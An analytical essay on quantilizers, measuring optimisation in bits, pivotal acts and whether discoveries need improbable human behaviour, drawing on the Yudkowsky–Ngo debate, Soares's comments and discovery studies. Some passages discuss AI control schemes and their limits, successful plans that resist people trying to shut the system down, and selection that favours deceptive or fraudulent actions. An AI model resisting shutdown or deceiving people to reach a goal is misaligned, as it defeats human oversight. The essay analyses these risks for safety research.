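Suppose each of a million scientists, working independently, has a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of making a certain discovery. Together they average 0.1 successes a year, so the chance of at least one success within T years is 1 − e^(−0.1T).

| What counts as one draw | Success probability p | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist, one working day | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 31.2 |
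| One scientist, one year | 10⁻⁷ | 23.3 |
| One scientist, a 40-year career | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.9 |
| A million scientists, one year | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| A million scientists, ten years | 63% | 0.7 |
| A million scientists, thirty years | 95% | 0.07 |

Every row describes the same discovery. It is wildly improbable as the work of a careful human, but it is also likely to happen within decades.

However, the lower rows rely heavily on independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the discovery is impossible with present instruments, and that otherwise each scientist finds it with probability 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year. A single scientist's chance in a year is still 10⁻⁷, so evidence about individuals can't distinguish this case from the independent one. But the community's chance over thirty years falls from 95% to about 50%, and adding more scientists wouldn't raise it much.

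A larger draw also includes more opportunities for harm. If a year of one scientist's work causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹², thirty years of the whole community's work causes one with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio d/p, which sets the harm bound, rises slightly, from 10⁻⁵ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, because p is already close to one and can't rise much further, while every extra year adds risk. Redefining the draw can therefore remove 23 bits from premise 1 without making the guarantee any stronger.

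To sample from thirty years of a scientific community's work, an AI must produce 30 million scientist-years of work. In principle, 300,000 copies of an imitated scientist, each running at a hundred times human speed, could do that much thinking in a year and have a good chance of success without any selection. But copies of one scientist tend to share the same blind spots, so their attempts are less independent, and cell cultures and telescopes would still run at their normal speed.

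### Resources and units

The measure in bits also needs a fixed time budget. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant pointed out that a search through every possibility scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The measure also depends on the surroundings. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the right default distribution is basically the entire problem.

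Premise 1 must therefore specify the laboratory, budget and tools that "a careful human" has. An AI may have resources that no human has ever had, such as the ability to read every paper in a field within hours. Nobody has data on what a careful human would do with that ability, so the designers would have to guess at the base distribution in the cases where they most wanted to use it.

The last choice is what counts as one draw, which could be a keystroke, a plan or a policy (a rule that specifies what to do in every situation). No single keystroke is a discovery, so a draw has to be long enough to contain the result. But any particular long draw is improbable, even when every part of it is ordinary. If a policy takes the most likely option at each of 1,000 decisions, and each of those options has a 90% chance, the whole policy has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵². This is the exact-text problem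 again, and the remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the policies that would produce the result.

"Try to prove the conjecture by induction" may be a fairly likely plan that nearly always fails. If a quantilizer chooses a plan and leaves its execution to chance, it can favour plans that tend to work but can't select a lucky execution. If the best available plan works 1% of the time, no value of q will raise the success rate above 1%. A quantilizer that selects among complete proofs could do better, because each option includes the execution.

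In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate the choice of unit. Its programmers optimized once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to optimize again in every game. Suppose that beating some opponent takes 20 bits relative to random moves, so that winning a hundred independent games takes 2,000 bits. If programmers who set out to write a chess program produce one this good with probability 2⁻³⁰, the same hundred wins take 30 bits relative to the programs they might have written. A sceptic can therefore reach an enormous figure by adding up the improbability of everything a successful project does, even if the project depended on one unusual idea.

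A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first represents vastly more optimization if we measure against all possible states of the world, but pressing either might take one bit if we measure against what a person standing there would do. The second measurement is the relevant one for a quantilizer, because it chooses among actions. A transformative outcome can therefore require few bits if someone has already built the button, though most of the difficulty is that usually nobody has.

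### Dividing up the options

Some critics object that quantilization depends on how we divide up the options. In the comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, a parent whose children earned points for trying new foods described arguments about which small changes made a food new. The parent wondered whether a superintelligence could similarly generate thousands of trivial variations on an effective but dangerous action.

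If a quantilizer counted options equally, splitting one option into many would be a serious problem. With ten plans, one of them dangerous, a random pick is dangerous 10% of the time. If the dangerous plan is split into 1,000 versions that differ only in the minute they start, there are 1,009 options and about 99% of them are dangerous.

Another commenter replied that the options come from a learned approximation of what trusted people do. Under such a distribution, splitting a plan into several versions divides its probability among them. A dangerous plan with a base probability of one in a thousand becomes 1,000 versions with a probability of one in a million each, which still add up to one in a thousand. If all the versions have the same proxy score, the quantilizer's chance of picking one of them does not change.

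But picking one particular version now takes 20 bits instead of 10, so counting bits for a single option is misleading. Yudkowsky's measure avoids this problem because it uses the total probability of all options that are at least as good, and trivial divisions don't change that total.

The objection still applies where no human record supplies the probabilities. Suppose an AI must choose a dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, and its designers have no data, so they spread the probability evenly. A dose above 900 has a 10% chance if they spread it evenly over milligrams, but a 1.5% chance if they spread it evenly over the logarithm of the dose. Neither choice is more neutral than the other. The same difficulty affects any proposal to choose at random among acceptable states of the world, because there is no standard list of the world's states.

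Finer divisions also matter when the proxy scores the new options differently. "Write to the investors" is a single option in a list of plans, but a quantilizer that selects among complete letters can favor the most persuasive ones, some of which may be fraudulent. The guarantee still holds because d includes the fraudulent letters that humans write, though the agent has more options to select from.

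### A quantilizer as an optimizer with a short output

An informal proof posted on an AI safety forum connects selection to the length of an AI's output. It compares a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ to a perfect optimizer that can choose any strategy specifiable in n bits. Up to a constant number of extra bits, the two perform equally well at any goal. The proof assumes a base distribution in which a strategy that takes n bits to specify has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ.

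The first half shows that the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Let S be the best strategy that n bits can specify. By assumption, its base probability is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ for some modest constant c. Now take a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. The strategies that score at least as well as S have a total probability of at least q, because S is one of them, so they fill the quantilizer's entire top fraction. Every draw therefore does at least as well as S. (A careful version needs a code in which no description is the beginning of another. Without one, the gap may grow with the logarithm of n instead of staying constant.)

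The second half shows that the optimizer does about as well as the quantilizer. A short program can use a pseudo-random number generator to produce a long, fixed list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none of the first 16 × 2ⁿ entries belongs to it is about e⁻¹⁶, or one in nine million. To specify one of these entries, the optimizer needs n + 4 bits for its position and a fixed number of bits for the program that builds the list. It can therefore specify a strategy that the quantilizer might have drawn, and since it picks the best strategy it can specify, it does at least as well as that one.

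For the task with p = 2⁻³⁰, reaching even odds of success required n = 29 bits of selection, roughly the information in five words of English.

The author concluded that quantilizers were a failure. People at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and had generally found this unsatisfactory. If a quantilizer is just another AI with a restricted output, it should have the same problems.

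That conclusion depends on the assumption about short descriptions, which human behaviour doesn't satisfy. Some plans are easy to describe but almost nobody carries them out. Suppose 20 bits are enough to specify a way of crashing the market, and a human trader does it once in 10¹² draws. If the plan has the highest score, an optimizer with 20 bits of output chooses it every time. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁰ that selects from human behaviour chooses it at most about once in a million draws. The first half of the proof fails here because the plan's base probability is far below 2⁻²⁰.

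The second half still holds if the optimizer already has a program that imitates humans, because it can then use its bits to choose from a list of human-like strategies. If it also has to specify the imitator, the constant becomes enormous. This suggests a better version of the equivalence for a human-like base, in which the quantilizer resembles an imitator of humans whose random choices are controlled by a powerful optimizer limited to n bits. For the coffee robot, an agent that picks from the best quarter of human attempts is like an imitator plus an optimizer that supplies two bits.

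With n bits, that optimizer can pick the best of 2ⁿ imitated actions, which is best-of-N sampling with N = 2ⁿ. The restriction on output doesn't remove harmful actions from that set, so its value depends on how rare they already were among human actions. The proof is a sound objection to quantilizing over arbitrary programs, but it doesn't refute quantilizing over human actions.

### Limiting what a system knows

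An older proposal also limits information for safety, but in a different part of the system. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagined AI systems that could improve other AI systems, but whose knowledge and plans nobody could see. He suggested using them to make a learner as small as possible while keeping its general ability to learn. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something.

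Such a learner would have little room for facts about the world. The process would tend to remove the vocabulary of Chinese, for example, because it takes a lot of space to store, is easy to teach later, and can't be deduced from general principles. Detailed plans for acting on the outside world also depend on such facts. People would then teach each copy of the learner one specialty, control the information it received, and restart it from a saved state after each task so that it couldn't accumulate knowledge. Drexler's examples of possible specialties are theorem proving and hypersonic aircraft design.

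These limits apply to what the system contains, receives and remembers, but they don't cap the length or rarity of its answers. The system could still deliver an aircraft design that runs to millions of bits and that no human engineer would ever produce. The closest the proposal comes to limiting solutions is a catalogue that stores past designs in compact form, partly to make them easier to search and reuse.

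A quantilizer is protected by staying close to human behaviour, whereas Drexler relies on the system's ignorance. A system that knows nothing about people or politics should have difficulty planning against them, however unlikely a human would be to produce its designs. The weak point is that someone must judge what a capable system could infer from the knowledge it has, which Drexler concedes may sometimes be extraordinarily hard. Drexler also warns that specialist systems that are safe separately could be dangerous when people combine them, and that no sharp line separates designing a circuit from planning a strategy.

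## Pivotal acts and the claim that no human-like behaviour achieves them

Premise 1 is most plausible when the outcome is a pivotal act. A scientist might make a great discovery by chance, but nobody expects a careful person to end the danger from AI in an ordinary week of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, goes further, arguing that humanity needs a pivotal act to survive and that nobody knows of one within present human reach.

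### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for events that settle the outcome of AI development for the better, or drastically improve the odds. The main example is ending the period in which some actor could destroy the world with AI.

Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that doesn't, and dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. A card that raises the proportion of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but changes the game too little to be pivotal.

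Many wonderful things are not pivotal by this standard, such as Arbital's examples of curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. Its candidates for pivotal acts include making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive and using a limited AI to prevent every hostile superintelligence. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

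Arbital's definition is deliberately strict because people can link almost any project to humanity's survival through a long enough chain of effects. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the definition.

Pivotal acts are defined so strictly that they are only a small part of the transformative outcomes people hope for. This matters for the argument about quantilizers because even if we proved that no human could perform a pivotal act, we would learn little about the chance that a human cures a disease.

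### Why Yudkowsky thinks one is needed

Yudkowsky set out his case in September 2021, in an online conversation about artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. AGI is AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of subjects as people can. In the best case Yudkowsky could foresee, only a few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and they could all decide not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would make it that powerful.

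In his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky assumed that within two years of one actor gaining the power to destroy the world, five more would have it. He argued that restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the danger, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms.

Some invented numbers show why the leader's own caution would not be enough. If five other actors each have a 10% chance per year of destroying the world, the world has a 59% chance of surviving one year, a 35% chance of surviving two and a 0.5% chance of surviving ten. A perfectly safe AI changes none of these figures unless the leader uses it to reduce the risk from the others. The conclusion depends on the risk staying high year after year, and people who expect safety methods to spread along with the technology would use smaller numbers. Others accept that the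 world must change course but object, as *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* does, to relying on a single act by a single agent for the whole change.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanomachines that operate in the open air and melt all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He says this is not his actual proposal but a rough indication of how powerful the act must be, and in 2022 he called it a mild overestimate. He told Ngo he had another act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely but was also far outside what is politically acceptable. Since he did not say what it was, nobody else can estimate how likely it is to succeed or check whether it needs a superhuman AI.

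### From failure to find an act to a tiny probability

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a pivotal act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, but as far as he could tell no such act existed. He added that the act would require being noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering. Otherwise, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people he could find to perform it directly.

This argument rests on a failed search, so its strength depends on how much people have searched. Suppose that 200 people have each spent ten years looking for a pivotal act they could carry out, and that each person-year succeeds independently with probability p. If p were 1 in 670, there would be a 5% chance of 2,000 person-years without a success. The failure is therefore good evidence that the act requires more than about 9.4 bits of optimization, but we can't infer from it whether the true figure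 is 12 bits or 50. If p were 1 in 670, a quantilizer with q = 1/335 would have an even chance of success. With a harm probability d of one in a million, its harm bound would be only about 0.03%.

Besides citing the failed search, Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that failure should be expected because the other actors don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. A plan that works against determined opponents of equal ability, everywhere in the world and within two years, is plausibly much rarer than 1 in 670. But this argument is qualitative. It makes a very small p believable but doesn't establish whether p is larger or smaller than d, and the harm bound depends on that comparison.

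The inference also assumes that people keep working at their present speed and in their present numbers. One of Arbital's own examples relaxes this assumption by having a limited AI scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would do a century of thinking in less than four days, and the group would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. Arbital counts this as pivotal, even though the researchers would still have to solve the problem of making AI safe and might fail.

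If one researcher has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving the problem in a year, success is a 17-bit outcome for that researcher. The fifty fast researchers would very probably solve it within a year, provided they didn't share too many blind spots. Everything they did would still be human-like behaviour.

The whole act is still hard, since Arbital's version needs an AI that can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology just to scan the brains. But the example shows that an act can be beyond present humans either because it requires ideas no human would ever have or because it requires more human thinking than anyone can fit into two years. Selecting a single brilliant action from the base distribution can deal with the second problem, but so can running many ordinary human-like workers very fast, which needs much less selection.

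### Alignment research as a candidate

Ngo suggested a pivotal act, which was to make faster progress than humans can on the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ngo expected AIs to become very good at understanding the world before they became dangerously good at seeking power, and thought that such AIs might do most of the remaining research.

Yudkowsky thought that solving alignment was one of the worst tasks to give an AI. An AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and may have to model human psychology in great detail, and both abilities are dangerous in a system that people don't yet know how to align. He would rather use a superintelligence to engineer nanosystems, which he considered less dangerous, though still lethally so.

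Ngo replied that research consists of solving intellectual problems, which seems safer than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every AI output affects the world. In his view, an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a subject where harmful strategies are also easy to find.

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed more closely about mathematics. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that his view ruled out very little. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. One could then try to build a system that learned a vast number of shallow proof patterns by practising against itself and found the proof without understanding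 mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it a plausible way to save the world.

He added that if anyone found a pivotal act that consisted only of producing machine-checkable proofs, it would immediately become the obvious research priority. Arbital takes the same position on an AI that may only report whether a preselected theorem has a proof. MIRI would make such a system a high priority if someone thought of a way to save the world with it, but nobody has.

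Ngo wanted to extend the point from theorems to science, and Yudkowsky gave several reasons why science is harder to make safe. A computer can check a formal proof, but humans have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientists also form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist, unlike a theorem prover, must model that world. Designing an experiment also means searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between rival hypotheses, which is a form of planning how to affect the world.

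Ngo saw these as differences of degree. An AI that analyses a file of results from a particle collider interacts much less with the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI restricted to data from a collider it had neither built nor run would be meaningfully less dangerous, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that ability. He cared less about how much an AI affects the world than about which abilities it needs to affect it at all. For example, he said that making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be almost as hard as making a million.

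Ngo also proposed limiting how long an AI can pursue a goal. An AI trained on experiments that last hours or days might lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky already counted such limits among the sensible precautions for a pivotal act, though he did not think all the precautions together would make it safe. But he told Ngo, "If you can save the world using a rock ..." He thought the discussion kept returning to what people would do with an AI once they had weakened it.

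Yudkowsky replied similarly to the idea of an AI that only writes plans. He said he could easily write a program that safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world, because it need only print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But if an AI's plan is useful, there must be some reason why people had not already thought of it. He argued that finding such a plan takes an accurate understanding of many complicated things, and that an AI with that understanding is dangerous if its aims are even slightly wrong.

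This reply conflates two kinds of difficulty. A plan can be hard to find but easy to follow, like a short proof, and its rarity among human ideas does not by itself make it harmful. In the quantilizer argument's terms, Yudkowsky has given a reason to think that p is small. To show that the risk given success is large, he relies on a further claim about minds. Just as any system that learns to drive red cars well will be very close to one that drives blue cars, he expected an AI that could design nanosystems to be very close to one that could outwit its operators. He said that people might avoid this with enough skill, but not by default.

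The conversation did little to test the claim that no easier pivotal act exists. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but agreed to work within it. He also said that his views on such acts were not very specific and that he would rather discuss how minds work than geopolitics. Most of the argument was therefore about how dangerous a sufficiently powerful AI would be, rather than Yudkowsky's estimate of how much power a pivotal act needs.

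### Plans that contain a reasoner

Commenting in January 2022 on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by Raemon (2022), Soares argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. For a research programme of 40 experiments, each with three possible results, a complete plan would have to cover about 12 quintillion possible histories (3⁴⁰), although only one of them would happen. The planner would also have to work out in advance which new theory each surprising result would call for.

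People avoid this by leaving the later decisions to someone who can think, which Soares describes as using a reasoner to compress the plan. The instruction "Run the experiment, then work out what the result means" is short only because it relies on a capable reader.

Soares therefore expects one of four responses when someone asks an AI for a plan to save the world. The AI may report that it found no plan, or it may run out of memory or time. It may return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, in which case people have to align that reasoner. Or it may ask for observations as they come in and suggest one action at a time, with no explanation that people can follow. The AI itself is then the reasoner they have to align, and calling it a planner doesn't make it any less dangerous.

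This matters for a quantilizer that selects among human plans. If a plan leaves its later decisions to ordinary people, the quantilizer selects only the opening instructions, and success still depends on people who are no more capable than before. If the plan is to build a powerful AI and let it decide, the harm bound still applies, because d includes the catastrophes people cause by trying this. But on Yudkowsky's view, nearly everyone who builds such an AI with present methods will cause a catastrophe. Harm would then be far more common than success among such plans, so d/p would be well above one and the bound would rule nothing out. Yudkowsky's assumptions therefore support premise 4 as well as premise 1, at least for a base distribution in which people sometimes build AGI.

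Soares had made a related point in his notes on the 2021 conversation. A plan that reliably steers history towards one result has to correct for any obstacle, including people who try to shut the system down or change its goal. If this is right, plans that succeed are more likely than ordinary plans to resist human control, which makes them riskier than the average plan.

However, human institutions offer some evidence against this. A public health campaign may adapt to setbacks for decades and still stop when the government withdraws funding. Soares would presumably reply that such campaigns are too weak to be pivotal.

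How far a plan can be compressed without a reasoner depends on the task. Soares used chess as an example of a game too complex for a complete list of moves. Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, thought a page of instructions might let a weak player beat one particular expert once. Two others discussed whether a superintelligence could write a book that would help a beginner beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen. Even if the beginner could memorize 1,000 moves perfectly, there would soon be more possible replies than the book could cover, and the commenter who had favoured the idea gave up on lists of forcing moves. He left open how much a perfect book could teach someone about chess in general.

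Soares accepted that there are degrees of compression short of a full reasoner. He also thought it plausible that a huge amount of fast trial and error could cure cancer without a full reasoner. He knew of no pivotal act that looked that easy, but he encouraged people to keep searching for very specific examples.

### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

Yudkowsky put the claim in its strongest form in his 2022 list. He wrote that nobody had named a "pivotal weak act" because "nothing like that exists". Such an act would have to stop every other AGI project from destroying the world a year later, and the AI that performs it would have to be safe simply because it is weak. The act would also have to be something that people can't already do without the AI.

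One proposal Yudkowsky rejected was to have GPT-4, then unreleased, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thought this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. People can also easily build something safe but useless, such as a sponge (Yudkowsky's example) or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it (Arbital's).

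Yudkowsky wrote that if people can't solve the problem now, they are turning to a system that can do things they weren't close to working out themselves. That doesn't follow, because a system can also help by doing far more of the things people could work out than they could do in the time available. Whether many weak AIs working together would still be safe because each one is weak is a separate question, which anyone who claims that no weak pivotal act exists needs to answer. Yudkowsky would object that the work is alignment research, which he considers dangerous for an AI to do at all. But that danger doesn't show that human-like work could never succeed.

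In another item on the list, Yudkowsky noted that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. An AI therefore has to do well at a task it has never practised. For a quantilizer, this means that its human data contain no examples of success, and its proxy must correctly score a successful pivotal act when nobody has ever seen one. If the proxy was trained only on failures and minor successes, it may give high scores to plans that merely look impressive, and no amount of selection would then make success likely.

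But Yudkowsky's safety standard is surprisingly low. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If we count that as the catastrophe and require certain success, d need only be less than half of p, not fifty times smaller as under the 1% limit. A quantilizer could meet this standard at 30 bits of selection or more if careful humans who kept trying would succeed at least twice as often as they caused a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky doesn't believe they would.

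### Political will

Some acts that people cannot perform today are physically easy. Ngo mentioned two in 2021. One was to monitor every potential AGI project well enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to produce evidence of the danger so compelling that the world's key decision-makers would hold back progress.

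Yudkowsky replied that governments would not accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that any monitoring they would accept could not save the world once the knowledge had spread. He added that AI would contribute little to such a scheme, so people could already do it if it were possible. He thought that providing compelling evidence would take superhuman manipulation, which he called just about the worst domain for trying to align an AI.

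By 2025 Yudkowsky was publicly campaigning for an agreement between governments. That year he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, though the reviewer is less confident of this. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize".

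A treaty of this kind would do much of what melting the GPUs was supposed to do, and people would carry it out by ordinary means. Researchers who have drafted such an agreement believe it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They concede the political will does not yet exist.

Yudkowsky may still think a treaty very unlikely, and prefer it because he thinks that building a superintelligence to do the job would almost certainly end in disaster. But his position does change what we can claim about pivotal acts in premise 1. People know of at least one act that might work and that needs no superhuman ideas, but not enough governments are willing to perform it together.

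The probability that several governments all agree is hard to express in bits, because governments influence one another. If five governments each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the probability that all five would agree is 1 in 100,000, or 16.6 bits. If one government had a 10% chance of agreeing, and its agreement raised each of the others' chances to 60%, the probability would be about 1 in 77, or 6.3 bits. A scandal or a serious accident could change the probability again within a month.

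A quantilizer that advises a single official can select only what that official says and does, not the decisions of all five governments. It would tend to favour whatever influences other people most, which might be an honest warning or a very effective deception. The base distribution contains both, so the harm bound depends on how often careful officials mislead people disastrously compared with how often they bring about a treaty.

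## Whether scientific breakthroughs are chains of unsurprising steps

Critics of premise 1 have a better case with scientific discoveries than with pivotal acts, because people have already made thousands of discoveries. They argue that a breakthrough looks improbable only from its starting point. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted the structure of DNA, but the people who found it mostly did what a competent colleague might have done with the same information. If that is typical, an AI that imitates competent researchers should also make breakthroughs, with little or no selection.

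One reply is that a natural step is usually one of several. Suppose a discovery takes 20 steps, and at each step four continuations look reasonable but only one is fruitful. A researcher who picks among the four at random always takes a reasonable-looking step, but follows the whole fruitful path with probability (1/4)²⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Picking the fruitful continuation requires two bits of selection at each step, so the whole path requires 40 bits.

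This total depends heavily on the assumptions. If two of the four continuations work at every step, the total is 20 bits. If a thousand different paths lead to the same discovery, it is about 30 bits. If experts' instincts let them choose the right continuation 90% of the time, it is three bits, and about one expert in eight would follow the whole path on the first attempt.

The 40-bit figure also assumes that nobody turns back. Suppose instead that each step takes a month, that the researcher learns at the end of the month whether it was fruitful, and that after a wrong turn the researcher picks again at random. Each step then takes four months on average and the discovery takes 80, with about a 99% chance of success within ten years. Later feedback makes the search much longer:

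| When a wrong turn becomes apparent | Average number of steps worked |
|---|---|
| After every step | 80 |
| After every second step | 320 |
| After every fifth step | 20,480 |
| Only at the end | 22 trillion |

At a month per step, the third row comes to about 1,700 years. In the first row the researcher still ends up on a one-in-a-trillion path, but the world has done the selecting by exposing about 60 wrong turns along the way. (If a quantilizer makes the choices instead, all 20 of them count against its harm bound.)

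The reply therefore needs more than natural steps. Either experts must usually prefer the fruitful branch, or wrong turns must show themselves early.

### Discovery as search

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, thought discovery was ordinary problem solving, meaning a search through possibilities guided by rules of thumb. In the 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, Simon, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described BACON, a family of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, BACON computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product. It stops when it finds a combination that stays constant.

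These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P:

| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (Earth = 1) | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 |
| P (years) | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Given the program's rules, none of these steps is surprising.

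People can do this too. In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people Kepler's data without saying what the numbers meant, and four of them found the law. That success rate corresponds to only 1.8 bits of improbability. Kepler, however, published his first attempt at a rule relating distance to period in 1596 and did not find the right one until 1618. Qin and Simon had already chosen the two relevant columns for their participants. If an astronomer might have tabulated 20 quantities, there are 190 pairs to compare, and choosing the right pair takes 7.6 bits before any work on the formula begins. BACON shows that the last part of a discovery can be routine, which is a weaker claim than Simon's general one.

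Another of Simon's programs, KEKADA, bears more directly on where surprise comes from. Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988 how it retraced Hans Krebs's discovery in the early 1930s of how the liver makes urea. Krebs found that adding the amino acid ornithine along with ammonia sped up urea production far more than he expected. KEKADA generates an expected result before each experiment and investigates when the actual result violates it. The surprising fact came from the experiment, and the response to it was fairly standard. A cautious imitator of biochemists might well have responded the same way if it had been able to run the experiment.

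### Independent discovery

If discoveries follow from what everyone already knows, several people should often make the same one. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later analysed 264 such "multiples", of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and the rest had more. He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that many appear to have a single discoverer only because the others stopped work when they saw the result in print.

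These lists measure surprise against a whole scientific community, which makes them weak evidence about individuals. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this point with a larger list of 579 multiples, published in 1979. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events. With an average of 0.7 discoverers per discovery, the fit is close:

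| Number of discoverers | Simonton's list | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 452 |
| 3 | 104 | 106 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 3 |

An average of 0.7 means the community makes a given discovery about half the time, which is one bit. But if a thousand people could have made it, each had only a 0.07% chance, or 10.5 bits. So we should expect multiple discovery even if every discoverer was very lucky. The same distribution implies that about half of the discoveries within reach were not made, which conflicts with the idea that they were inevitable.

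The Poisson fit does not prove that luck was responsible, because nobody knows how many discoveries had one discoverer or none, and other mechanisms could produce similar counts. The lists also treat loosely similar inventions as the same. But the timing counts against the strongest version of Merton's view. Only about a fifth of his multiples fell within a single year, and about a third took ten years or more. If the state of knowledge had made the next step obvious, the gaps should mostly have been short.

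Simonton's own theory is that scientists combine ideas more or less by chance and keep the few combinations that work. He supported it with the finding that a scientist's influential papers increase roughly in proportion to their total papers, and that the share that succeed does not steadily improve over a career. If experience taught scientists which branch was worth pursuing, that share should rise. The finding supports the rejoinder, though experienced scientists may choose harder problems, which would hide an improvement in judgement.

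AI companies may now be producing multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one group. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, implies that no reasonably small set of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds, with Anthropic's somewhat stronger. Even if neither company knew of the other's work, models trained on much the same literature are less independent than two naturalists on different continents. Still, the coincidence suggests that systems at this level could find a proof fairly easily, however unlikely a human mathematician was to find one.

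### Unusual combinations

Two very large studies measured how surprising papers were. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers across all sciences. For every pair of journals that a paper cited together, they compared the pair's frequency with its frequency when citations were shuffled at random. They counted a paper as conventional if its typical pair was more common, relative to chance, than the typical pair in most papers, and as novel if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance. A "hit" was a paper among the 5% most cited in its field eight years after publication.

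About 9.1% of papers that were both conventional and novel became hits, compared with 5.8% of those that were only conventional, 5.3% of those that were only novel, and 2.1% of those that were neither. The papers most likely to become hits therefore combined mostly familiar material with a small unusual part. We would expect this pattern if breakthroughs were long chains of ordinary steps with one or two odd ones.

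The effect is modest, however. A paper with the best profile has a 9.1% chance of being a hit, compared with a base rate of 5%, which is a gain of 0.9 bits. Moreover, most hits are not transformative.

Feng Shi and James Evans used a more demanding baseline in a 2023 *Nature Communications* article on about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model learned which keywords and which cited journals tended to occur together in earlier work, then predicted which combinations would appear next. It distinguished real new combinations from random ones more than nine times out of ten, so most research is quite predictable. But papers with combinations the model had rated unlikely were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. This supports the rejoinder more strongly than Uzzi's result, because it measures how far papers departed from what the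 recent literature made likely, rather than from a random shuffle.

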